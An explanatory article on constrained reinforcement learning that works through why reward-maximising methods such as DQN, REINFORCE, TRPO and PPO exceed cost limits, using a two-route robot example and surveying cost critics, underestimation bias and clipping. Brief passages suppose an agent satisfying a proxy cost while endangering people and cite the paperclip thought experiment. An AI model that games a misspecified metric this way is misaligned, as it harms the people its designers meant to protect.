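# Why reward-maximising reinforcement learning violates constraints

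## The constrained decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many applications have other requirements too. A robot has only so much energy, for example, and a drone should fly fast without damaging itself. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, called the cost, within a limit. Standard learning methods don't use this limit in their calculations, and the policies they learn generally exceed it.

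### States, actions and rewards

At each step of its task, the agent observes a state (for a robot, perhaps its position and battery charge), takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that the designer has chosen to express how well the task is going. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process, or MDP. Many tasks end, for example when the robot reaches its destination, and then restart. Each run is called an episode.

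A policy, written π, gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy may pick different actions at random.

To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual score starts from the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most methods weight later rewards less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

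return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, and it favours agents that reach their goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Chance affects the environment and often the policy too, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. The score is therefore the expected return, J_R(π), and standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises it. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes this as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal".

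Methods differ in how they find that policy. A value-based method estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to make these estimates. A policy-gradient method directly adjusts the policy's parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, in small steps in the direction that raises J_R. REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) work this way, although PPO also learns value estimates to make its steps less noisy.

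Both families of algorithms pursue the same objective, so an omission from the objective affects both. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes in its summary of Sutton and Barto that value functions and policies are tools an algorithm may or may not use, and that neither is part of the definition of reinforcement learning.

### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second signal. At each step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit on how much cost is acceptable. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. The cost can measure anything the designer wants to restrict, such as energy, collisions or time in a forbidden area. (Control engineers often use "cost" for the very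 thing a controller minimises, in effect a negative reward. In a CMDP cost and reward are separate.)

A policy now has two scores. Alongside its expected return it has an expected cost, which adds up the costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on in the same way:

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here E stands for the expectation, the average over all the ways an episode could go. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

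where d is the limit. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. If a task has several costs, each has its own limit, and a feasible policy must respect them all. There are other kinds of constraint, for instance on the cost of every single step, but a limit on expected cost is a common choice in the research.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as reducing the set of possible policies to the feasible ones, those that satisfy the constraint. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Kushwaha and colleagues add the assumption that at least one feasible policy exists, since otherwise the problem has no solution.

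The limit and the expected cost must also be on the same scale. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) raises this issue because many tasks set their limit on the undiscounted total for an episode, while the theory often uses discounted sums. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step for 1,000 steps has an undiscounted total of 1,000, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted total is just under 100. It would violate a limit of 150 on the undiscounted total but satisfy the same limit on the discounted total.

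### The two-route robot

A small example shows the conflict between reward and a cost limit. A robot chooses between two routes once per episode. The short route earns a reward of 10 but crosses a restricted area, which incurs a cost of 1. The long route earns 6 and incurs no cost. The designer limits the expected cost to 0.2 per episode.

Each episode has a single step, so discounting plays no part, and one number describes the whole policy: the probability p of taking the short route. The two scores are:

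J_R = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

J_C = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

| Policy | Probability of short route | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 0 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Short one time in five | 0.2 | 6.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | No |
| Always short | 1 | 10 | 1 | No |

Expected reward increases with p, so the reward-maximising policy always takes the short route, and its expected cost is five times the limit. Only policies with p of at most 0.2 are feasible. The best of these has p = 0.2 and an expected reward of 6.8.

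This best feasible policy is stochastic. The only feasible deterministic policy always takes the long route, which lowers expected reward by 0.8. A single constraint is enough to require randomness here, although Kushwaha and colleagues, reporting Altman's results, connect that need with tasks that have multiple constraints. The need for randomness is awkward for methods such as DQN, which normally pick the single highest-valued action.

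A robot following a feasible policy can still enter the restricted area. Each episode has a cost of either 0 or 1, and 0.2 is only the average. Over 1,000 episodes, a robot following the best feasible policy would cross the area about 200 times. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that CMDPs in general give statistical guarantees over many episodes but do not prohibit individual violations. A designer who cannot accept even one crossing has to set the limit at 0, which leaves only the long route.

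### The claim and its qualifier

The claim that standard methods fail on such problems comes, in the form examined here, from a survey of constrained methods by Liu, Halev and Liu (2021), *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. ("Model-free" means that the agent learns from experience alone, without a model of how its environment responds.) Value-based and policy-gradient methods maximise reward directly, they write, and applying them as they stand to a CMDP would result in "policies that do not respect constraints in general". They name three difficulties:

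- Policy learning becomes a constrained optimisation problem, which is more complex than maximising reward alone.
- Constraints are diverse, which makes the problem difficult to formulate.
- An agent with no prior knowledge of its environment has to learn by trial and error, and will inevitably violate the constraints as it does so.

The survey gives no proof or experiment to support the claim, but the argument for it is short. An unconstrained method searches all policies for the highest expected return, while the solution to the CMDP must be a feasible policy. The two can reach the same return only if some reward-maximising policy is also feasible, and nothing in the unconstrained search favours that outcome. For the two-route robot, the highest return is 10 without the constraint and 6.8 with it. *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on automated tutoring, reports the same conflict in a learning experiment,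 where unconstrained training came close to the maximum return but violated constraints in nearly every episode.

The robot fails because cost does not appear in the quantity it maximises. Even if it knew both rewards and both costs in advance, it would take the short route every time. DQN and PPO fail for the same reason. The three difficulties are not needed to explain this failure, since the robot's problem has one simple constraint and the optimisation takes one line of arithmetic. They explain why a CMDP is hard to solve even for methods designed for it.

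The qualifier "in general" allows for exceptions. Suppose the designer raises the robot's limit from 0.2 to 1. Taking the short route every time has a cost of exactly 1, so the reward-maximising robot now complies, but only by luck, because it would take that route under any limit.

The constraint no longer binds. A constraint binds if removing it would raise the best return that a policy can achieve. For the robot, the best return is 6 + 4d for any limit d between 0 and 1, so the constraint binds below 1, and each extra 0.1 of limit raises the best return by 0.4. From 1 upwards, the best return stays at 10. The constraint is slack at a limit of 1.5 because the best policy stays 0.5 below the limit.

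A constraint binds when removing it would raise the maximum achievable return. Every policy that achieves this higher return therefore breaks the limit. An unconstrained method can then comply only if it fails to maximise return, for example because it has learned badly.

When the constraint does not bind, a reward-maximising robot may comply, but compliance is not assured. If the short route gave a reward of only 5, the robot would take the long one and satisfy any limit. If both routes gave 10, every value of p would earn the same reward, so the robot could settle on any value from 0 to 1, and nothing in the reward would keep p below 0.2.

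How often constraints bind depends on the task. Designers presumably set most limits because they expect the most rewarding behaviour to exceed them, so constraints probably bind in most cases.

### What it means to break a limit

The claim by Liu and colleagues is primarily about the trained policy. After training, the robot takes the short route every time, and its expected cost is 1. Checking for this failure requires only the trained policy and enough episodes to estimate its cost.

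Policies that the agent tries during training can also break the limit. Suppose the robot starts by choosing its route with a coin toss. Its expected cost is 0.5 from the first episode, and 1,000 such episodes produce about 500 crossings, compared with about 200 for a policy at the limit. If a constrained method later lowers p to 0.2, the final policy is feasible, but the earlier crossings have still happened. That may not matter in a simulator, but a physical robot will have really made those crossings.

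Mani and colleagues distinguish the violations that accumulate during training from the expected violations of the final policy, and regard both as worth measuring. The two can differ even when a method works as intended. According to Liu and colleagues, methods designed to limit cumulative cost often exceed the limits during training and still produce a final policy that respects them.

A different kind of failure occurs when the cost signal does not measure what the designer meant it to. Suppose the designer wants to prevent injuries to people in the restricted area and uses the number of crossings as a proxy. A robot that could also choose when to cross might do so in only one episode out of five, but always at the change of shift, when the area is full of people. Its expected cost would be 0.2, exactly as required, but it would still endanger people.

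Murphy discusses the related problem of a misspecified reward, using Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because its user forgot to specify constraints such as not killing people. Even when the user specifies a constraint, the cost function can be wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) describes specifying it correctly as a major difficulty, especially when numerical values are involved, and observes that people find it easier to recognise an unsafe pattern in a whole sequence of states and actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the limit as unknowns to learn.

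Liu and colleagues take the cost signal as given. Their claim is about whether the trained policy keeps its expected cost within the limit, and their third difficulty is about violations during training. A method could do well on both even if the cost signal measured the wrong thing.

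## Why value-based methods ignore the constraint

Q-learning is the classic value-based algorithm, and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. Neither uses the cost at any point in its calculations.

### The Q-learning update

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning compares its current estimate Q(s, a) with a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

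The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The target is therefore the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, going by the current estimates. If the episode ends at s′, the target is simply r. The algorithm then moves its estimate part of the way towards the target, with a step size α between 0 and 1:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [target − Q(s, a)]

The rule comes from the Bellman equation, according to which the true optimal values, written Q*, equal the average of their own targets.

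The two-route robot finishes each episode in one step, so its target is the reward itself. If both estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5, the estimate for the short route rises to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on towards 10. The estimate for the long route rises to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6. The robot therefore takes the short route and exceeds its limit.

Most tasks have far too many states for a table of estimates. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate the value of every action from images of the screen, and it outperformed earlier methods on six of the seven games they tried. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

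1. The agent acts. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate (the greedy choice), but with probability ε it acts at random. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory, which holds the most recent million frames.
3. It draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes the target for each. The random draw breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive steps.
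4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error, (target − Q(s, a))².

A later version from 2015 learned 49 games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it computed its targets with a frozen copy of the network that was updated only occasionally, so that the targets did not shift with every adjustment.

None of these steps uses the cost. Stored transitions do not include it, so the agent could not recover it from memory later. The images might show a restricted area, and the network might learn to recognise it, but training would encourage this only if it helped the network predict reward.

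More training doesn't help either. Q* depends only on the rewards, the transitions and γ, so an agent that learns it perfectly has learned the values of the unconstrained problem. If the designer moved the cost from the short route to the long one, Q-learning would still arrive at the values 10 and 6 and the same policy, though that policy would now comply with the constraint. De Cooman and Suykens (2024) point out more generally, in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, that model-free methods have no inherent mechanism for imposing constraints on behaviour.

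### Filtering actions with a cost critic

A designer could bring the cost in by subtracting it from the reward, which changes the quantity that the agent maximises. An obvious alternative leaves the reward alone and trains a second estimator, a cost critic. It estimates the future cost of an action, Q_C(s, a), in the same way that Q estimates future return. Its target is

cost target = c + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

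where c is the cost just incurred and a′ is the action that the agent would take next. Before each choice, the agent discards every action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. It then takes the highest-valued action among the rest.

For the robot, a perfect cost critic gives 1 for the short route and 0 for the long one, so the filter removes the short route. The robot then always takes the long route, earns 6 instead of 6.8, and uses none of the limit.

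The filter loses 0.8 because it can only allow or forbid an action, whereas the best feasible policy mixes the two routes. A better critic can't recover this loss, because both cost estimates are already exact. The loss grows as the limit rises. At a limit of 0.99, the filter still forbids the short route, although the best feasible policy would take it 99% of the time and earn 9.96.

### Why the best feasible policy may be random

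In an unconstrained MDP, choosing the greedy action doesn't reduce return. If a policy mixes two actions in some state, its value there is the weighted average of the two actions' values, which can't exceed the larger one. Putting all the probability on the better action therefore gives at least as much return. Doing this in every state gives a deterministic policy that is optimal from any starting state.

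A limit on expected cost undermines this argument because moving probability to the action with more reward may also raise the cost, as it does for the robot when p goes above 0.2. A CMDP may therefore have no deterministic optimal policy.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example in which the best policy also depends on where episodes start. There are two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, with no reward and no cost, or move right, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which can offset positive costs. (The cost here is the negative of a second reward that Szepesvári requires to be at least 0.) The cost limit is 0. The discount factor γ is also 0, so only the first step counts.

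Let β be the probability that an episode starts on the left, and m the probability that an agent on the left moves right. Then:

J_R = βm + (1 − β)

J_C = βm − (1 − β)

The constraint J_C ≤ 0 requires m to be at most (1 − β)/β. Reward increases with m, so the best policy uses the largest m allowed, up to 1. Szepesvári describes this policy by its probability of staying, which is (2β − 1)/β when β is at least 0.5.

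| Probability of starting on the left (β) | Best probability of moving (m) | Expected reward | Best expected reward without randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Episodes that start on the right leave slack in the constraint, which the agent can use in episodes that start on the left. The more often it starts on the right, the more often it can move when it starts on the left without violating the constraint.

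In the left state, a value-based method would learn that moving has a return of 1 and a cost of 1, and that staying has 0 for both. These four numbers are the same for every β, since they describe what happens once the agent is on the left. Any rule that chooses an action from these numbers alone must therefore make the same choice for every β, but the best choice ranges from always moving to never moving, so no single table of state values can yield the best policy for every β. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a similar left-right example, in which the best policy also depends on the starting distribution and is usually stochastic.

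The same difficulty can arise in the middle of an episode. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses a CMDP that Haviv constructed in 1996, in which the policy that is optimal from the initial state is no longer optimal from a later state. The paper's solution is to account for how much of the limit the agent has already used. The simple filter ignores earlier costs. If an agent has already incurred a cost of 0.1 and its next action has a cost of 0.2, a filter with a limit of 0.2 allows the action, and the total cost reaches 0.3.

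Some CMDPs do have deterministic optimal policies. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) shows that one exists when the starting state and all later states vary continuously, so that no single state has a positive probability. The policy can then use variation in the state in place of a random choice. Suppose the robot also measures the air temperature, which varies continuously and affects neither reward nor cost. It could take the short route on the coldest fifth of occasions and the long route on the rest. This deterministic policy earns the full 6.8.

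A deterministic solution exists, but DQN would still not find it, because DQN chooses greedily on reward values. Those values are 10 and 6 at every temperature, so DQN always takes the short route. Adding the filter makes it always take the long one.

Whether a deterministic policy can be optimal also depends on the type of constraint. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a deterministic optimal policy exists when the constraint must hold at every point an episode can reach. If the robot's limit had to hold both before and after it chose its route, a single crossing would violate the limit, and the filter's answer would be correct.

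A designer may also prefer a deterministic policy for practical reasons. Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability, which become harder if, say, each customer sees randomly chosen content on a website. But in the worst case, insisting on a deterministic policy loses as much as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy.

Considering only deterministic policies can also make the problem harder to solve. Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. His proof takes a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and turns it into a CMDP.

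### Moving the restriction into the update

Filtering can fail even when the best feasible policy is deterministic. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small tree of paths. At the first junction, the lower path leads safely to a reward of 2. The upper path leads to a second junction, where one branch passes through an unsafe state to a reward of 3 and the other leads safely to a reward of 1.

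Ordinary Q-learning gives the upper path a value of 3 (ignoring discounting), because the maximum in its target uses the value of the best branch at the second junction. The agent therefore goes up. A filter allows this step because the step itself is safe and a safe branch lies ahead. At the second junction, the filter blocks the branch worth 3, so the agent gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have had on the other path.

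The agent chose the upper path because of a reward that it was never going to be allowed to collect. Kalweit and colleagues correct this by restricting the maximum inside the target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over safe actions a′ only

The upper path now has a value of 1 and the lower path a value of 2, so the agent takes the lower path. Filtering actions after learning changes which actions the agent may take, but not the learned values. Restricting actions inside the update also changes the values, so forbidding an action affects every earlier decision that could lead to it.

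In larger trees of this kind, the restriction also made learning faster. Kalweit and colleagues compared their method to Q-learning with a very large negative reward for unsafe states. Their method needed about 25% fewer samples when the tree had one distracting branch, and up to 90% fewer when it had ten.

They then applied the idea to DQN in a simulation of motorway driving. The agent could keep its lane, move left or move right, and its reward depended on how closely it kept to a desired speed. It had to avoid unsafe lane changes, keep right when there was room, and make no more than two lane changes in ten seconds. All the methods learned from the same 500,000 recorded transitions.

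Over ten training runs, in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles, constrained DQN was the only method that satisfied all the constraints at every step, and it also drove fast. DQN with a filter applied afterwards did worst and never changed lane. The tree example suggests this may be because the filtered agent's values included manoeuvres that the filter then ruled out.

These results depend on the kind of constraint. A separate planner predicted whether a lane change would be safe, and driving straight always counted as safe, so the agent did not have to learn which actions were safe. Only the limit on lane changes required a learned estimate, and that estimate covered just the next five steps. The cost critic would have a much harder estimate to learn if the constraint limited the total cost of a long episode.

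The method also still learns a deterministic policy. Kalweit and colleagues prove only that a version of it finds the best deterministic policy for the constrained problem. The improvement makes no difference for the two-route robot, because its episode lasts one step and there is no next action to restrict.

### When the cost estimates are wrong

So far we have assumed that the cost estimates are exact. In practice, a cost critic is usually a neural network trained on limited data, and its errors do more harm than one might expect.

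Suppose an agent has ten actions, each with a true cost of 0.25, and the limit is 0.2. All ten should fail the filter. But the agent's cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. An action looks safe if its error is at least one standard deviation below the mean, which has a probability of about 16%. The probability that all ten look unsafe is therefore 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%, so at least one action passes the filter about 82% of the time.

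Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but selection introduces a bias because the agent takes an action only if its estimate is low enough, and low estimates are more likely to be too low. The figure would be 16% with a single action, so the danger grows with the number of actions. A neural network's errors for different actions are probably correlated, which would bring the figure below 82%, but the agent would still favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

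The problem gets worse when a method minimises estimated cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe a form of Q-learning that does this while the agent is over its limit, using the cost target c + γ min Q_C(s′, a′). In the example with ten actions, the lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.17, although every action has a true cost of 0.25. This underestimate then enters the target for the previous state, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

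Selection distorts reward estimates too, since the maximum in the ordinary target favours actions whose value is overestimated, but these errors often matter less than errors in cost estimates. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that inaccurate reward estimates can still be useful if they rank the actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate must be compared with a fixed limit. If the robot overestimated both rewards by 3, it would compare 13 with 9 and make the same choice as before. If a critic underestimated every cost by 0.1, an action with a true cost of 0.25 would be estimated at 0.15 and accepted under a limit of 0.2. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) draws the same distinction for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

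Wu and colleagues measured the bias in a constrained version of soft actor-critic, or SAC. SAC isn't purely value-based, because it trains a separate policy on Q estimates, but like DQN it learns from a replay memory. Such methods are called off-policy because much of their data comes from earlier policies. The constrained version adds a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. On two example tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the critic's cost estimates with the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit. They expect the problem to be worse for off-policy methods, since a critic trained on old data is less accurate about the current policy.

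On-policy methods, which learn only from fresh data, also underestimate cost. Gao and colleagues tested two that were designed for constraints, using the average cost over 1,000 episodes as the true value. Both methods' estimates were consistently too low during training.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found the same in simulated navigation tasks, where a robot incurs a cost only occasionally. Early in training, their critics underestimated the cost, and the robot exceeded its cost limit both while collecting data and in tests. Random exploration also causes violations, but they regard underestimation as "the major bottleneck" when costs are this sparse. Later in training, the bias shrank towards 0 and the costs settled below the limit.

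The usual remedy is to make the cost estimate pessimistic. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data and take their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so the estimate is higher for actions on which the critics disagree. Gao and colleagues keep a memory of unsafe states and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. For learning from recorded data, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the cost estimates of unsafe and unfamiliar actions. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) restricts the maximum in the target to feasible actions, as Kalweit and colleagues do, and sets a stricter limit than the real one to leave a margin for error.

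Wu et al. and Gao et al. both report fewer violations with their corrections. This is consistent with underestimation causing violations but doesn't prove it, because a more cautious estimate would tend to reduce violations even if the original were unbiased.

Caution also reduces reward. In the example with ten actions, suppose the agent adds 0.1, or two standard deviations, to every cost estimate. The chance that at least one unsafe action passes falls from 82% to about 1%, but an action with a true cost of 0.1, half the limit, now passes only half the time. Wu and colleagues try to recover some of the lost reward by keeping the policy stable near the limit, where new data can make the critics agree more closely, which reduces the margin.

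## Why policy-gradient methods ignore the constraint

Unlike DQN, policy-gradient methods can settle on any value of p, including the robot's best feasible policy, p = 0.2. They still take the robot past its limit because their updates raise the expected reward, which for the robot means raising p even after it reaches 0.2.

### The policy-gradient formula

Write τ for a complete episode, R(τ) for its return and P(τ) for its probability under the current policy. The expected return is then the sum of P(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. A policy-gradient method needs the gradient of this sum, ∇J_R, which is the direction in which a small change in the parameters θ raises J_R fastest. The derivation has three steps:

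1. Changing θ changes how likely an episode is, but not the return of that episode. So ∇J_R is the sum of R(τ)∇P(τ).
2. By the chain rule, ∇P(τ) = P(τ)∇log P(τ). This turns the sum into an average over episodes, which the agent can estimate by running some.
3. P(τ) is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. The others have a gradient of 0.

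The result is the policy-gradient formula:

∇J_R = E[R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(a|s)]

The sum runs over the steps of the episode. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same derivation and traces its second step to work by Williams in 1992.

 

The term ∇log π(a|s) points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the return determines how strongly the update pushes that way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this basic form credits every action in an episode with the same total return. Most methods therefore replace the return with the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. Subtracting V(s) makes the estimates less noisy but leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so an equal push on every action cancels out.

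A policy-gradient update makes actions with above-average returns more likely and actions with below-average returns less likely. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives this interpretation and builds its advantage estimates from terms of the form r + γV(s′) − V(s). These terms are calculated only from rewards and predictions of reward.

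REINFORCE and standard PPO don't compute the cost gradient ∇J_C, although the agent could easily estimate it from the episodes it has already run. The same derivation gives ∇J_C if the total cost of an episode replaces R(τ).

### The robot's path past the limit

For the two-route robot, let one parameter θ set the probability of the short route through the sigmoid function:

p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

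The slope of this function is p(1 − p), and expected reward is 6 + 4p, so the gradient is

∇J_R = 4p(1 − p)

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.10, below its limit of 0.2, and each update adds the exact gradient to θ (a step size of 1).

| Updates | Probability of short route | Expected reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 6.40 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 6.55 | 0.47 |
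| 2 | 0.204 | 6.81 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 7.31 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.762 | 9.05 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 9.83 | 0.16 |

The policy exceeds the limit at the second update, and p then tends to 1. The table would be the same whether each crossing had a cost of 1 or 1,000. A smaller step size only delays the violation. With a step size of 0.1, it occurs at the 18th update.

The update increases p even after episodes in which the robot avoids the restricted area. At p = 0.10 the average reward is 6.4, so the short route has an advantage of 3.6 and the long route an advantage of −0.4. Because the long route's advantage is negative, an update after an episode on that route makes it less likely.

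Convergence proofs confirm that this isn't peculiar to the example. The robot's task is a bandit, a problem with one decision per episode. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient updates from sampled rewards converge to the reward-maximising policy even if the step size never shrinks. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to constant step sizes of any magnitude. When the constraint binds, the reward-maximising policy violates it, so these updates are guaranteed to converge to a policy that breaks the constraint.

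Convergence can be slow, though. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a similar guarantee for MDPs with many states, but adds that convergence time can grow exponentially or worse, notably when the best action starts with a probability close to 0. If the robot started at p = 0.001, it would need about 250 updates of size 1 to exceed its limit. A designer who checked the cost after 200 updates would find a feasible policy and might conclude that the method was safe.

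These proofs cover policies with a separate parameter for each action in each state. With a neural network, the method may settle on a policy that is only locally optimal, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes. That policy could satisfy the constraint, but only by chance.

### Why ascent does not stop at the best feasible policy

Gradient ascent stops only where the gradient is 0. At the robot's best feasible policy, p = 0.2, the gradient is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is larger than the 0.36 at the start. If the robot began at this policy, one update with step size 1 would take it to p = 0.32.

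A constrained optimum satisfies a different condition. When the policy is exactly at its limit, and under mild technical assumptions,

∇J_R = λ∇J_C

for some number λ that is at least 0. To see why, suppose the two gradients pointed in different directions. Some small change in θ would then raise reward without raising cost, so the policy could not have been the best feasible one. At the optimum, every small change that raises reward must also raise cost.

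The robot's cost gradient is p(1 − p), or 0.16 at p = 0.2, so λ = 0.64/0.16 = 4. λ is also the slope of the best return, 6 + 4d, with respect to the limit d. An algorithm that updates the policy until ∇J_R = 0 will not stop at p = 0.2, where ∇J_R = 4∇J_C.

A limit of 0 is a special case because the best feasible policy is then p = 0, where both gradients are 0. A robot that never tries the short route never learns about its reward. But no finite θ gives exactly p = 0, and from any p above 0 the updates move p further from 0.

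The designer could stop training when the cost reaches the limit. This would work for the robot, given small enough steps, because its policy has only one parameter and must pass through p = 0.2 on the way up. With more than one decision, training generally reaches the limit at a policy other than the best one within the limit.

Suppose the robot passes two restricted areas per episode, and a shortcut through either adds 4 to its reward. The first shortcut has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 0.1, and the limit on their expected total is still 0.2. If the policy starts by taking each shortcut with probability 0.1, the two probabilities rise together because the rewards are the same. The policy reaches the limit when both are about 0.18, and the shortcuts then add 1.45 to expected reward. The best feasible policy always takes the second shortcut and takes the first one time in ten, which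 adds 4.4. Stopping training at the limit keeps the policy feasible, but by then the first shortcut accounts for most of the allowed cost.

### Trust regions and clipping

Some policy-gradient methods contain a constraint, which makes it easy to overestimate how safe they are. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The distance is measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. At each update, TRPO searches for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose average divergence from the current policy is at most δ. This set of policies is called the trust region.

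The algorithm limits how much each update changes the policy because data collected under the current policy are a poor guide to policies that behave very differently. Schulman and colleagues prove that, in the theoretical version of the algorithm, expected return never falls from one update to the next. The practical version approximates the theoretical one. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the same kind of bound on performance, where performance means reward.

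The robot's reward and cost both rise with p, so this guarantee that reward never falls means that cost never falls either. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the robot again starts at p = 0.10. The first update goes to the edge of the trust region, at p = 0.148. The next trust region is centred on this policy, and the second update reaches p = 0.202. The robot has now exceeded its cost limit, even though each update satisfied the divergence constraint.

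*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the ordinary update alongside one for CMDPs. Both maximise J_R within a certain distance of the current policy, but only the CMDP update also requires J_C(π) ≤ d.

PPO replaces the trust region with something simpler. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. The objective for each sampled action is

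min(ratio × A, clipped ratio × A)

where the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2 if the clipping range is 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio exceeds 1.2. For an action with a negative advantage, it stops rising once the ratio falls below 0.8.

A robot that starts at p = 0.19 is just inside its limit. Samples of the short route push p up until clipping stops them at 1.2 × 0.19 = 0.228, which is already over the limit. Samples of the long route have a negative advantage, so they keep pushing p up until that route's probability has fallen from 0.81 to 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.648, at which point p is 0.352. Between 0.228 and 0.352 the push is weaker but still upwards.

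Clipping doesn't prevent the policy from changing enough to push the ratio outside the clipping range. In *The Clipping Function in PPO*, Qiang Liu (2026) explains that clipping only removes the incentive to move the ratio further and "does not impose a hard constraint on the density ratio". Other features, such as starting each update from a ratio of 1, usually keep the change moderate. The implementation described in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* documentation also ends an update early if the estimated KL divergence grows too large.

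*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and Tan) modifies the objective to pull back ratios that have gone too far. Even a perfect cap on the ratio would not enforce the robot's limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. With a cap of 1.2, p could rise from 0.10 to 0.12, 0.144, 0.173 and then 0.207, exceeding the limit at the fourth update.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO by training policies on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or a penalty, mostly because of a very bad result on one task, and 0.82 with a clipping range of 0.2. This is evidence that clipping makes learning more reliable, but the scores measured total reward, not whether the policies satisfied a constraint.

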